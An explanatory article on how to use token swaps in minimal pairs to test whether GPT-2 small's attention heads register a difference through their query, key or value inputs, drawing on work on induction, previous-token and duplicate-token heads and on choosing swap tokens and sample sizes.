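# Testing which token differences an attention head responds to, through its query, key and value inputs

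## What an attention head reads and what it means to be sensitive to a token

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, use attention heads to carry information from one place in a text to another. Each head takes in the text through three inputs, called the query, the key and the value. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks work, want to know what each head responds to. One way to find out is to replace a single word, keep the rest of the text the same, and measure the change inside the head. The replacement is called a token swap, and the two texts form a minimal pair.

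*Tracing Distinguishability Through Transformer Processing with Stochastic LayerNorm* (Murphy, 2026) compares the sentence "A stranger suddenly appeared beside the tall iron front gate" with a copy that has "visitor" in place of "stranger". The model is GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models that OpenAI published in 2019, which has 144 attention heads. Working out which heads can distinguish the two sentences, and whether they do so through the query, key or value, requires a fairly exact picture of what a head reads.

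### Tokens, the residual stream and layer normalisation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. GPT-2's list has 50,257 entries. "Stranger" and "visitor" are one token each here, so the two sentences line up position by position and differ only at the second token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, takes texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and has 124,439,808 parameters, according to *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which retrains it from random weights.

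The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector of the same length that encodes the token's position in the text. As *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) explains, this sum is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, twelve attention heads read the stream and add their outputs to it, and then a small feed-forward network (an MLP) does the same. The MLP processes each position separately, so only the heads can move information between positions.

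Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. A difference between two texts therefore persists in the stream as well. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) points out that GPT-2 never renormalises the stream itself, so a disturbance in one layer carries through additively to the output.

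Heads do not read the stream raw, though. Before each read the model applies layer normalisation to the 768 numbers $x$ at a position:

$$\tilde{x} = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of those 768 numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are vectors learned in training, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. This step is the first that can erase a difference between stream vectors. If two vectors differ only by a positive scaling factor, or by the same constant added to every entry, they come out identical, so no head in the layer can distinguish them.

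Layer normalisation can also change a head's inputs because of a difference the head does not read. Suppose a swap adds a vector to the stream in a direction the head ignores, and $\sigma$ rises by a tenth as a result. Everything the head does read then shrinks by about 9%. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested how much GPT-2 depends on this division by $\sigma$. They replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed number, one normalisation at a time, while training the model a little further. GPT-2 small ended with a prediction loss of 3.08 on held-out web text, against 3.01 for a control that had the same extra training and kept its normalisation.

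So the model can learn to work without the division, with a small loss in performance, but ignoring the division in the original model can make estimates inaccurate. When Baroni and colleagues treated $\sigma$ as constant to estimate each head's direct effect on GPT-2 small's output, the estimates were off by 49% of the average true effect.

### What one head computes

From the normalised stream $\tilde{x}$, a head makes three shorter vectors at every position:

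$$q_i = W_Q\,\tilde{x}_i + b_Q \qquad k_j = W_K\,\tilde{x}_j + b_K \qquad v_j = W_V\,\tilde{x}_j + b_V$$

The query $q_i$ represents what position $i$ looks for, the key $k_j$ what position $j$ offers for matching, and the value $v_j$ what position $j$ passes on if the head attends to it. In GPT-2 small each of the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ turns 768 numbers into 64. The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position up to and including $i$. This gives the attention scores, which a function called softmax turns into attention weights that add up to one:

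$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}} \qquad\qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Finally the head averages the values with those weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ turns the 64 numbers back into 768, which the layer adds to the stream at position $i$:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Softmax normalizes scores across positions, so each position's attention weight depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own. Three positions with scores 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a swap raises the third score from 0 to 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first position loses more than a third of its weight, even though its own key has not changed. Raising all three scores by the same amount does not change any weight. For this reason, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues,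 2025), which breaks attention scores down into contributions from interpretable features, warns that explaining a score does not by itself explain the attention pattern. One may also need to know why the head did not attend elsewhere.

A head's query and key affect only its attention weights, and its value affects only what the head moves. Elhage and colleagues turned this into a standard division of a head into two parts. The QK circuit, with matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, with matrix $W_O W_V$, determines what it writes once it attends there. To justify this division, they propose a thought experiment in which we run the model once, record every attention weight, and run it again with those weights frozen. In their simplified transformers, which have no MLPs or layer normalisation, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens,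 so the OV circuit can be studied alone.

A token swap can thus affect a head through its query, key or value input. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used the same three routes to trace how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the heads that copy the name into the answer, they focused on the query, because the values seemed to be used only for copying and the keys, which come from early in the sentence, probably held little task-specific information.

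A label such as L5H8 (head 8 of layer 5, both counted from zero) refers to a head in one particular set of trained weights. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained GPT-style models repeatedly from different random starting points and looked for each head's closest match in the other runs. Heads in the middle layers matched worst. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of attention patterns was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. A retrained copy of GPT-2 small may therefore not have a head like L5H8 in the published model.

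### Why a head misses most differences

The key matrix $W_K$ maps 768 numbers to 64, so it must discard some information. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the normalised stream at some position in the "stranger" text and in the "visitor" text. The two keys differ by $W_K\delta$, since the bias cancels. The vectors $\delta$ for which $W_K\delta = 0$ form a space of at least 768 − 64 = 704 dimensions. A difference that lies wholly inside this space is present in the stream but has no effect on this head's key. The query and value matrices have their own such spaces, which need not coincide with the key's, so a head may respond to a difference through one input and miss it through the other two.

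Most real differences fall only partly inside a blind space. If $\delta$ points in a random direction in 768 dimensions, a projection onto 64 perpendicular directions keeps on average 64/768, or one twelfth, of its squared length. Murphy uses a statistical distance instead of squared length and finds that random 64-dimensional projections preserve about 0.1 of it. A head that keeps about a tenth of a difference is therefore doing no better than chance, and only a much larger share would suggest that training has shaped the head to read it.

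The weights alone give some idea of what a head can read. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) treats each of a head's matrices as a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream and measures how far one head's output subspace overlaps with a later head's query, key or value subspace. The score runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 64 for identical ones, and two random subspaces of this size would score a little over 5 on average. The method needs no text, but it can only show that a later head could pick up what an earlier one writes. Testing whether the earlier head writes the difference between "stranger" and "visitor" requires running the model on particular sentences.

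### Before, at and after the swapped word

The two runs can differ only from the swapped token onward, because the stream at a position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. At "A", the first word, the runs are therefore identical in every layer.

The vectors at the second position differ from the outset because the model looked up two different embeddings. One can still check how well a head's key or value separates the two words there, but the difference is not evidence that information has moved through the text.

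The eight words from "suddenly" to "gate" are informative because they enter the model with the same embeddings in both texts, so any later difference at those positions must come from attention. In the first layer, the queries from "suddenly" onward are the same in both runs, and the only keys and values that differ are those at the second position. A head that attends from "suddenly" back to "stranger" writes information about that word into the residual stream at "suddenly". From the next layer on, the queries, keys and values at "suddenly" can also differ, and other heads can pass the difference to later words.

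If the key of a head in layer 5 differs between the two texts at "suddenly", an earlier head must have moved information about the preceding word to that position, and the layer 5 head's key projection must read it. Induction heads also need keys that contain information about the preceding token, because they continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token last time.

### Present, preserved, used

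To call a head "sensitive" to stranger versus visitor can mean three different things, and they call for different evidence.

Saying that a head is sensitive to a token difference can mean that the difference is present in the head's input. This is almost always true. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that under standard initialisation and training, two different texts almost surely produce different states at the last token. Every position is the last token of the text up to that point, so the result also covers every position after a swapped token. They also compared 100,000 sampled texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same last-token state in GPT-2 small or any other model they tried. Given GPT-2 small's states at every position in one layer, their algorithm rebuilt 100 texts of 20 tokens each without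 a mistake.

In exact arithmetic, the "visitor" text affects everything downstream, even if only in the seventh decimal place. It is more useful to ask whether the difference is large enough to matter, which requires a standard of precision. Murphy sets one by adding noise to every read of the stream, which hides small differences.

Sensitivity to a token distinction can mean that the distinction survives the projection into the query, key or value. In this sense, a head can register a distinction through its key, for example. A projection can lose a distinction present in its input but cannot create a new one. Whether a distinction survives depends only on the inputs at one position and one projection matrix, so one can test it without knowing what the rest of the head does.

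Being sensitive to a token distinction can also mean that the distinction changes what the head does, which depends heavily on the rest of the head. Suppose the key at "suddenly" is $k$ in one text and $k'$ in the other, and a later position has the same query $q$ in both. The score changes by $q \cdot (k - k')/8$, which is zero if the query is perpendicular to the difference, however far apart the keys are. Even if the score changes, the head's output may barely change after softmax. Raising a score by 0.69 roughly doubles a small weight, but doubling a weight of 0.001 barely changes an average in which another position holds 0.99. A changed value likewise affects the output only in proportion to the weight on its position.

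Murphy acknowledges this gap and describes the analysis as one-sided. If two texts are nearly indistinguishable at a given read, whatever the head takes from that read must be nearly the same for both. If they are easy to distinguish, we learn only that the difference is available, not what it consists of or whether the head uses it. Even the first conclusion applies to only one read at a time. A head whose key at "suddenly" has lost all trace of the swap can still get the difference from the second position by attending to "stranger" directly.

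## What known kinds of head should respond to

Interpretability researchers have named several kinds of attention head and given an account of how each works. We can use that account to predict which of a head's inputs a token swap should change, then run the swap to test the prediction.

In a text of the form "A B … A", the token A is at position $p$, B is at $p+1$, and A appears again at a later position $t$. In Murphy's sentence, A could be "stranger" and B "suddenly", if the text later repeated the word "stranger".

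A previous-token head attends from each position mainly to the one before it and copies forward information about that token, so position $p+1$ then contains the information that the preceding token was A. A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier copy of it, here from $t$ to $p$. An induction head attends from $t$ to $p+1$, the position after the earlier A, and makes the model more likely to predict B next. A fuzzy induction head does the same when the earlier token is only similar to the current one. For example, after "visitor" it might make "suddenly" more likely because "suddenly" followed "stranger" earlier in the text.

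Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, in transformers with two layers and no MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked them through the training of 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They argued that these heads may account for most in-context learning, which they defined as predicting late tokens in a text better than early ones. They supported this by removing heads one at a time in small models, but their evidence for large models is mostly correlational. Later work has relied most on their definition of induction heads by behaviour on random tokens, which they chose because a head's mechanism is hard to determine from the weights once a model has MLPs.

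### Scoring heads on random tokens

Suppose the text is a string of $n$ random tokens followed by the same string again. For a position $i$ in the second copy, the earlier occurrence of the same token is at $i-n$, and the token that followed it is at $i-n+1$. Averages of the attention weights $A_{ij}$ then give a score for each kind of head:

$$S_{\text{previous}} = \operatorname{mean}_i A_{i,\,i-1} \qquad S_{\text{duplicate}} = \operatorname{mean}_i A_{i,\,i-n} \qquad S_{\text{prefix}} = \operatorname{mean}_i A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

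The last is the prefix-matching score. With random tokens, a head can't attend to B simply because B is a plausible next word, as it could in ordinary English.

Duplicate-token and induction heads both respond to repetition, and shuffling the second copy helps separate them. Every token in the shuffled copy is still a duplicate, but the token that followed it in the first copy no longer predicts the next one. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) used this method on GPT-2 small with strings of 60 random tokens in *Weights Read and Write Features*.

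These scores measure only where a head attends. Whether it copies what it finds depends on the OV circuit. Multiplying out the path from a token's embedding through that circuit to the logits (the scores the model gives each possible next token before softmax) produces a square table. Each entry is how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. In a copying head, tokens mostly raise their own logits. Elhage and colleagues summarise the table with the ratio $\sum\lambda_i / \sum|\lambda_i|$, where $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. The ratio equals 1 when every eigenvalue is positive. They doubt this is a fully robust test of copying. Olsson and colleagues used a more direct copying score, which measures how far the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The two measures agreed well in small attention-only models.

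By one definition, an induction head must do both prefix matching and copying. A head that does only prefix matching attends to B, the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but may use it for something other than copying.

All of these scores are continuous, so any label depends on a cut-off. In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads give more attention, on average, to the previous token than to a token at any other fixed distance. L4H11 gives the previous token roughly a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined, while L3H3 gives it only about twice as much.

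In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) sets cut-offs on selectivity, which is a head's attention to the target position divided by a baseline for other positions. Xu requires a selectivity of at least 50 for induction heads and at least 100 for previous-token heads. The formula uses a fixed baseline of $1/(T-k)$ for a text of $T$ tokens with $k$ targets, which would limit selectivity to 255 on a 256-token text. But Xu reports selectivities in the millions, so the baseline must in practice be the head's actual attention to other positions. On that reading, a selectivity of 50 on a 256-token text means that about 16% of the head's attention falls on the target, and 100 means about 28%, so a head can qualify as an induction head while most of its attention is elsewhere.

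### How an induction head finds B

The residual stream at $p+1$ initially contains no information about A, so a head cannot attend more to the B that came after an A than to any other B unless an earlier head has written that information there.

Elhage and colleagues call this composition. In K-composition the later head reads the earlier head's output through its key; in Q-composition it does so through its query, and in V-composition through its value. The standard induction mechanism uses K-composition with a previous-token head:

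1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at $p+1$ attends to $p$ and writes to the stream "the token before me was A".
2. The induction head's key at $p+1$ reads that message.
3. Its query at $t$ reads the token there, which is A.
4. Key and query match, so $t$ attends to $p+1$. The value there carries B, and the head's output raises the logit of B.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, could read these steps almost directly from the weights of a small model. They trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs to complete a list of item-label pairs. The first layer's weights made each position attend to the one before. The second layer's weights compared the token at the current position with the token that the first head had fetched. In a simplified version of the model, they proved that training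 can move the weights in only 19 directions, and they found that an induction head needs three of them.

Olsson and colleagues instead tested the importance of the key by changing the architecture. They mixed each position's key with the key of the position before it, in a proportion learned in training, so that a head could access the preceding token without help from another head. This changed when induction heads formed during training, and the timing of the improvement in in-context learning changed with it.

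### What each swap should change

If the first A is replaced with another token and the rest of the text stays the same, the previous-token head still attends from $p+1$ to $p$, because its attention depends on position rather than on the token. Its query and key should therefore barely change, but its value at $p$ should change, so it writes a different output at $p+1$.

The duplicate-token head's key at $p$ no longer matches its query at $t$. The induction head's key at $p+1$ no longer matches its query either, because the message at $p+1$ now identifies a different token. The induction head's value at $p+1$ still carries B.

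Replacing the second A instead changes nothing before $t$, so the keys at $p$ and $p+1$ are identical in both runs. If a duplicate-token or induction head attends less to those positions, the cause must be a change at $t$, mainly in the query.

The table sets out these predictions. It follows from the mechanism alone, and none of its entries is a measurement.

| Kind of head | Swap the first A: inputs at $p$ | Swap the first A: inputs at $p+1$ | Swap the first A: attention | Swap the second A: inputs at $t$ |
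|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | V changes; Q and K hardly | No change | $p+1$ still attends to $p$ | V changes; Q and K hardly |
| Duplicate-token | K and Q change; V only if the head passes on which token it found | No change | $t$ attends less to $p$ | Q and K change; V as at $p$ |
| Induction | Q and V change; K does not | K changes; Q and V do not | $t$ attends less to $p+1$ | Q and V change; K does not |
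| Fuzzy induction | As for induction, but less for similar tokens | K changes, but less for similar tokens | $t$ attends less to $p+1$, depending on similarity | As for induction, but less for similar tokens |

The key at $p+1$ is the entry that singles out an induction head. The head's query and value at $p$ also change but, like any difference at the swapped position, these changes don't show that information has moved between positions. The query changes because every position forms one, and the query at $p$ matches earlier positions that come right after an A. The value changes because the head would copy A if a later position attended to $p$.

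That entry does not require a second A in the text. If the key of L5H5 (an induction head in GPT-2 small) at "suddenly" records that the previous token was *stranger*, it does so whether or not *stranger* appears again. Murphy's sentence can therefore test an induction head's key even though no noun recurs in it, and Murphy's measurements of GPT-2 small use it this way.

"No change" in the table needs a tolerance, because by the time a head in layer 5 reads position $p+1$, earlier heads have written information about A there. A value that keeps about a tenth of the difference, which is the chance level, counts as "no change", but one that keeps half does not.

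A useful control is to replace both A's with the same new token, so the text becomes "X B … X". The induction head's key at $p+1$ and query at $t$ both change, but they match again, so the attention should return. If a head loses its attention here too, its response must depend on which token is repeated.

Circuit researchers already use swaps like this, though mostly to see which heads affect the model's answer. For instance, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, a study of faster ways to find circuits, pair "Today, Claire visited the library. There Cl" with a copy that ends in "Tr". "Cl" is the A of the pattern and "aire" is the B, so the swap changes the second A. They compare the logit of "aire" with that of "istan", the ending of "Tristan". According to the table, an induction head's query at the last token should also differ between the two texts, but its key at "aire" should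 not.

For the fuzzy head, the size of the change matters. Swapping "stranger" for "visitor" should alter the key at $p+1$ about as much as swapping it for "carpet" if the head matches literally, but much less if it matches by meaning. The prefix-matching score cannot distinguish these heads, because every repetition in its random text is exact. Working out what a fuzzy head matches takes many swaps, and sometimes an analysis of the features in its inputs.

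Another induction mechanism would produce a different row. Elhage and colleagues note that in models with position embeddings in the residual stream, such as GPT-2, induction can also work through positions. An earlier head at $t$ could attend to the first A and copy its position, and the induction head's query would then match the next position. In that case, swapping the first A would change the query at $t$ but not the key at $p+1$, so the same swap can show which of the two algorithms a head uses.

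### How close real heads come to the ideal

In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a test of how well heads in two-layer attention-only transformers match their idealised descriptions. Scherlis replaced a head's attention scores with those an ideal head would produce, and measured what share of the loss difference between the intact model and the model without that head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact "A B … A" matches, or to the first token when there was no match, recovered about 65%. Also matching two tokens in a row, as in "A B C … A B", recovered another 10%.

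That leaves about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained by the simple rule. If a head matches two or more tokens, swapping the token *before* A should also change its key at $p+1$. A response to that swap is therefore not evidence against calling it an induction head.

An undated blog post, *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, analyzes a previous-token head in a similar two-layer model by running the model once with only position embeddings and once with only token embeddings. With positions alone, the attention score peaks sharply at the previous token. With tokens alone, the score is flat except at a special token that marks the beginning of the text. This only partly supports the table's first row, because the flat line is an average over many random sequences. No position gets a higher score from its token on average, but a particular swap could still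 change the key.

The same post reports that the position of the first A matters. With A right after the beginning-of-text token, the model gave B a probability of 0.055 when A appeared again. With A in the first position instead, the probability fell to 0.0000072, possibly because the model had learned to expect the special token there. Swapping the token at the first position of a text can therefore make a working induction head seem not to work.

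### Removing the previous-token heads

If induction heads depend on previous-token heads, removing those heads should destroy induction. Xu tested this on three openly available models: Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, which are ordinary transformers, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. Xu set the output of every head in the previous-token set to zero and counted how often the model's top prediction was B on 2,000 random texts of the form "A B … A". As a control, Xu removed randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

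| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy in the random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Induction nearly disappears in each model, as the mechanism predicts, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The models were poor at the task to begin with. OLMo started at 1% accuracy, or 20 correct texts out of 2,000, which is well above chance for a choice among some 10,000 tokens but leaves little accuracy to remove. In OLMoE, the random control alone removed nearly three quarters of the accuracy.

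Xu also removed the induction heads, three or four per model, and reports the same three random-control accuracies for that experiment as for removing the strongest previous-token heads. The previous-token heads sit in other layers, and there are two or three times as many of them, so a separate control would be very unlikely to match to two decimal places in all three models. The reported figures probably come from the induction-head experiment. Random controls can also vary widely. When Xu repeated one for a larger set of induction heads in Pythia 1B, nine random choices of heads gave accuracies from 0.65% to 36.05%.

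Only Pythia 1B gives a clean test of whether induction heads depend on previous-token heads. In OLMo and OLMoE, some heads belong to both sets, so removing the previous-token heads also removes some induction heads. In Pythia the sets don't overlap, and removing the previous-token heads still reduced the number of correct texts from 81 to zero. This is decent evidence that induction needs previous-token heads. It cannot show that the information travels through the induction heads' keys, because setting a head's output to zero hides that output from every later component.

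Removing a single previous-token head may have little effect on accuracy, seemingly because other previous-token heads can compensate for its loss. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters and 16.1% accuracy on the same task, Xu found that removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, while removing any one of three induction heads lowered it by five to ten.

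GPT-2 small behaves similarly. Suppose a prompt has the model copy a string in which "turtle" followed "ninja". Changing L4H11's attention so that it writes "the token before me was *ninja*" at "pirate" instead of at "turtle" hardly affects the prediction, probably because other heads still supply the correct information. Doubling L4H11's output as well makes the model give "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%. This comes closer than an ablation to testing step 1 of the mechanism, because it changes the information L4H11 writes and the model then copies the wrong token.

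### Previous-token heads that read the tokens

L4H11, the sharpest previous-token head in GPT-2 small, does not find its target by position alone, although the table's first row assumes that previous-token heads do.

GPT-2's head L4H11 still attends almost perfectly to the token just before the current one when the position vectors are averaged in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share one. The head must therefore distinguish neighbouring positions using some other signal. Such a signal exists partly because attention runs only backwards. Early heads that spread their attention evenly over all the tokens so far write a slightly different mixture at each position, and later heads can use these differences to tell positions apart. Blocking every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 also breaks L4H11's pattern, so the head depends on what those layers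 write.

The rougher previous-token heads in earlier layers, such as L2H2 and L3H3, appear to work by elimination. Their scores rise towards the most recent position, but they lower the score of any key that matches the current token, which leaves the previous token with the highest score. L4H11 then seems to combine the results from several of these heads. To detect a match, a head needs token identity in both its query and its key, so swapping a token should change Q and K in these early heads by more than the table's "hardly" suggests. Elimination also explains why previous-token attention is less reliable when the same token occurs twice in a row.

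Cao and colleagues found token content in L4H11's own query and key. They split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 simple components, each of which reads one direction, writes another and switches on only for certain tokens. They labelled components by those tokens, then traced the attention from "went" to "John" in the sentence Wang and colleagues had studied, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

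The strongest contributions to L4H11's attention came from general-purpose components that are active on almost every token of the prompt, and from query components for tokens that follow a name, paired with a key component for names. Deleting the general components from the weights weakened attention to the previous token at many positions. Deleting the name-related ones had the largest effect on the attention from "went" to "John". So L4H11 attends to the previous token partly because that token is a name and the current one follows a name.

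The same paper also traces the information into L5H5. L4H11 writes at "went" that the previous token is a name, and L5H5 reads this through a key component for tokens that follow a name. At the second "John", a query component for names matches that key component. Deleting the pair removed the induction pattern. This is K-composition at the level of individual components, with the signal in the key at $p+1$, as in the table. In the duplicate-token head L3H0, the query and key components that link the two Johns respond mainly to "John" itself. So does a value component that contributes to the head's "this is a repeat" signal. Swapping the name should therefore change L3H0's value at $p$ as well as its key.

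The description of L5H5 is still too coarse, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Their components encode "after a name", but an exact induction head needs "after John". By that description, "and", which follows "Mary", would match the second "John" as well as "went" does. L4H11 also writes a component for tokens that follow names like John, James and Joan, so the finer information reaches the residual stream. The decomposition may have missed the part of L5H5's key that reads it. The analysis also rests on a single prompt.

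Token swaps can separate these possibilities. If L5H5's key at "went" depended only on the components Cao and colleagues found, replacing the first "John" with "dogs" would change it, but replacing it with "Peter" would not. An exact induction head's key should change in both cases. The same swaps test L4H11. Its query at "went" should change with "dogs" if the head checks for a preceding name, and with neither swap if the head works by position.

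## Choosing the tokens to swap and the text around them

The word replaced, its replacement, the surrounding text and the number of pairs all limit what the result can show. For example, if a head's key at "suddenly" changes when "table" replaces "stranger", the key may depend on the exact word or only on whether the word names a person. A researcher has to try another replacement to tell which.

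### Keep the number of tokens equal

The replacement should have as many tokens as the original. GPT-2 adds a different vector at each position, so if one token became two, every later word would shift by one place and get a different position vector. The key at "suddenly" could then change even in a head that does not respond to the swapped word. Softmax would also spread the attention over one more position. A word that is one token in the middle of a sentence may split into several at the start of a text, where no space comes before it, so it is worth checking every pair with the model's tokeniser.

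*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares several ways of setting up such tests, all of which keep the number of tokens the same. For prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", Zhang and Nanda used only years that GPT-2 splits into two pairs of digits, so they could change "45" to "01" without changing "17".

Trimming the longer text to the length of the shorter one does not align their tokens. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, copies internal values between answers of different lengths only up to the length of the shorter one. The code runs, but it copies a value from the fifth token of one answer to the fifth token of the other, even if the two tokens are unrelated.

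### Decide how different the two tokens should be

"Stranger" and "visitor" are both singular nouns for people, so a head that responds differently to them must be using a finer difference, such as the exact word. "Table" differs from "stranger" in more ways and also makes the sentence less likely. The table below lists what a changed key at "suddenly" could mean for each of four replacements, judging by the words alone.

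| Replacement for "stranger" | What stays the same | What the key may depend on if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| visitor | Singular noun, person | The exact word, or a fine shade of meaning |
| dog | Singular noun, living thing | Person or animal, or anything finer |
| table | Singular noun | Living or not, or anything finer |
| quickly | Only the length | Part of speech, whether the sentence makes sense, or anything finer |

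A response to "visitor" is therefore more specific than a response to "quickly". If the head does not respond, the test with "quickly" rules out much more.

The replacement also has to fit the surrounding text. "Actor" would need "An" in front of it, which changes a second token. "Strangers" would clash with "A", and a head might respond to the bad grammar.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point about patching, which means replacing an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run and watching the output. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", one can take values from "The Louvre is in" to find the parts that deal with the landmark, or from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find the parts that store the language. Heimersheim and Nanda advise small changes for exploring and a wide range of changes for confirming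 a hypothesis. They also warn that a swap reveals only what differs between the two texts, so replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in "Angela Merkel is the leader of" will not find a component that responds equally to any political leader.

Murphy kept the changes small by swapping nouns within a category and discarding the swaps that altered the model's state most, because a large enough change shows up in nearly every head. Small changes can also test how strictly a head matches tokens. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) uses synonyms of earlier tokens to test heads in GPT-2 small that check whether the current token has appeared before. Across four heads, the false-positive ratio for synonyms ranged from 0.01 in the strictest head, which hardly responded to them, to 0.29 in the loosest.

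Two words that seem equivalent to a person may not be equivalent to the model. Researchers studied how a four-layer, attention-only transformer picks the next argument name in a Python docstring, the notes under a function that describe its arguments. Each line of these notes begins with "param", followed by an argument's name. The researchers replaced "param" with "arg", which a programmer would read as the same thing, without realising that the model treats "param" specially. L0H2, an early head that seems to supply the previous-token information for induction here, has a different attention pattern for certain tokens. The model also treats "self" differently from ordinary argument names.

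The swap was meant to remove one piece of information, but it also changed how L0H2 behaved. To catch this, one can compare the head's attention on both texts before interpreting anything else, and try several replacements. If "arg" gives one result and three other words give another, the first result is specific to "arg".

### Decide which occurrence to change and where to read the head

As the predictions for known heads show, changing the first occurrence of a repeated token tests something different from changing the second.

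Zhang and Nanda measured how much this choice matters on 500 sentences like Wang and colleagues' example, in which "John" appears twice and the answer is "Mary". They restored the output of one GPT-2 small head at a time from the original run, and counted a head as found if the resulting change was at least two standard deviations from the average across heads. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they found only one of the three heads that copy the name into the answer. When they left the second "John" alone and replaced the two earlier names with random ones, they found all three. But the second swap missed all four heads that steer the copying away from the repeated name, and the first had found three of them.

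This is probably because replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes which of the two names is the answer, while replacing the earlier names changes the names themselves but not their places in the sentence. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying both kinds of swap.

In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) choose each swap to fit the step they want to test. They study induction in models that mix ordinary attention with other kinds of layer, using texts of the form "Anna Oslo … Ben Rome … Anna", where the model should answer "Oslo".

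- To test whether information about "Anna" has reached "Oslo", they replace the first "Anna" and read the model at "Oslo".
- To test how the last "Anna" finds its target, they exchange the earlier names, which gives "Ben Oslo … Anna Rome … Anna", and read at the last "Anna".
- To test copying, they replace "Oslo" and "Rome" with other words, hold the queries, keys and attention weights at their original values, and read at the last "Anna".

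Exchanging the names, unlike introducing a new one, keeps the count of every token the same and changes only the pairing. A head that only detects that "Anna" is a repeat should therefore respond little to the exchange. Cheng and colleagues also change tokens further back. In "Anna chose Oslo … Ben chose Rome", the word before each city is the same, so only the name two places back distinguishes the cities.

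The position just after the swapped token is the natural place to start looking, and in Murphy's data the keys' selectivity falls towards chance at later positions. But information can move in several steps. In the docstring model, information about an argument's name moves to the comma after it in layer 1, then to the next argument in layer 2. The layer 3 heads that choose the answer read it at that next argument. Looking only at the comma would miss the last step.

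### Choose text in which the head is active

A head may do nothing in one text and respond strongly in another. The docstring researchers tested L1H4, which acts as an induction head in their task, on short texts in which the same token appeared before and after three random words. When that token was "param", L1H4 attended to the word after its first occurrence, as an induction head should. When it was a comma, L1H4 attended mostly to the comma itself and the last few tokens. For most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the beginning-of-text marker, which the researchers interpret as inactivity. Swapping ordinary words in such a text would make L1H4 look insensitive to tokens, when the text had not activated it.

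The surrounding text can also give the model other ways to reach the same result. In an ordinary docstring, the model could find the next argument by matching names, counting lines or ruling out names already used. The researchers added extra random arguments to the function so that the model could find the right answer only by matching names. The model's accuracy fell from about 75% to 56%, but swapping one name now tested the name-matching mechanism.

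### Use enough pairs

Zhang and Nanda used between 145 and 500 pairs or prompts in most of their experiments, Murphy used 80 noun pairs, and the docstring researchers used 50 prompts. The number of pairs needed depends on how much the response varies from pair to pair. Suppose the share of a difference that survives in a head's key has a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs. The average over 25 pairs has a standard error of 0.04, so a head would need to average 0.18 to be two standard errors above the chance level of 0.1. With 80 pairs, about 0.145 would be enough.

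Testing every head requires stronger evidence for each one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with three inputs each, or 432 measurements, and about ten of them would exceed two standard errors by chance even if no head responded to the token difference. A simple remedy is to select heads using half of the pairs and test them on the other half.

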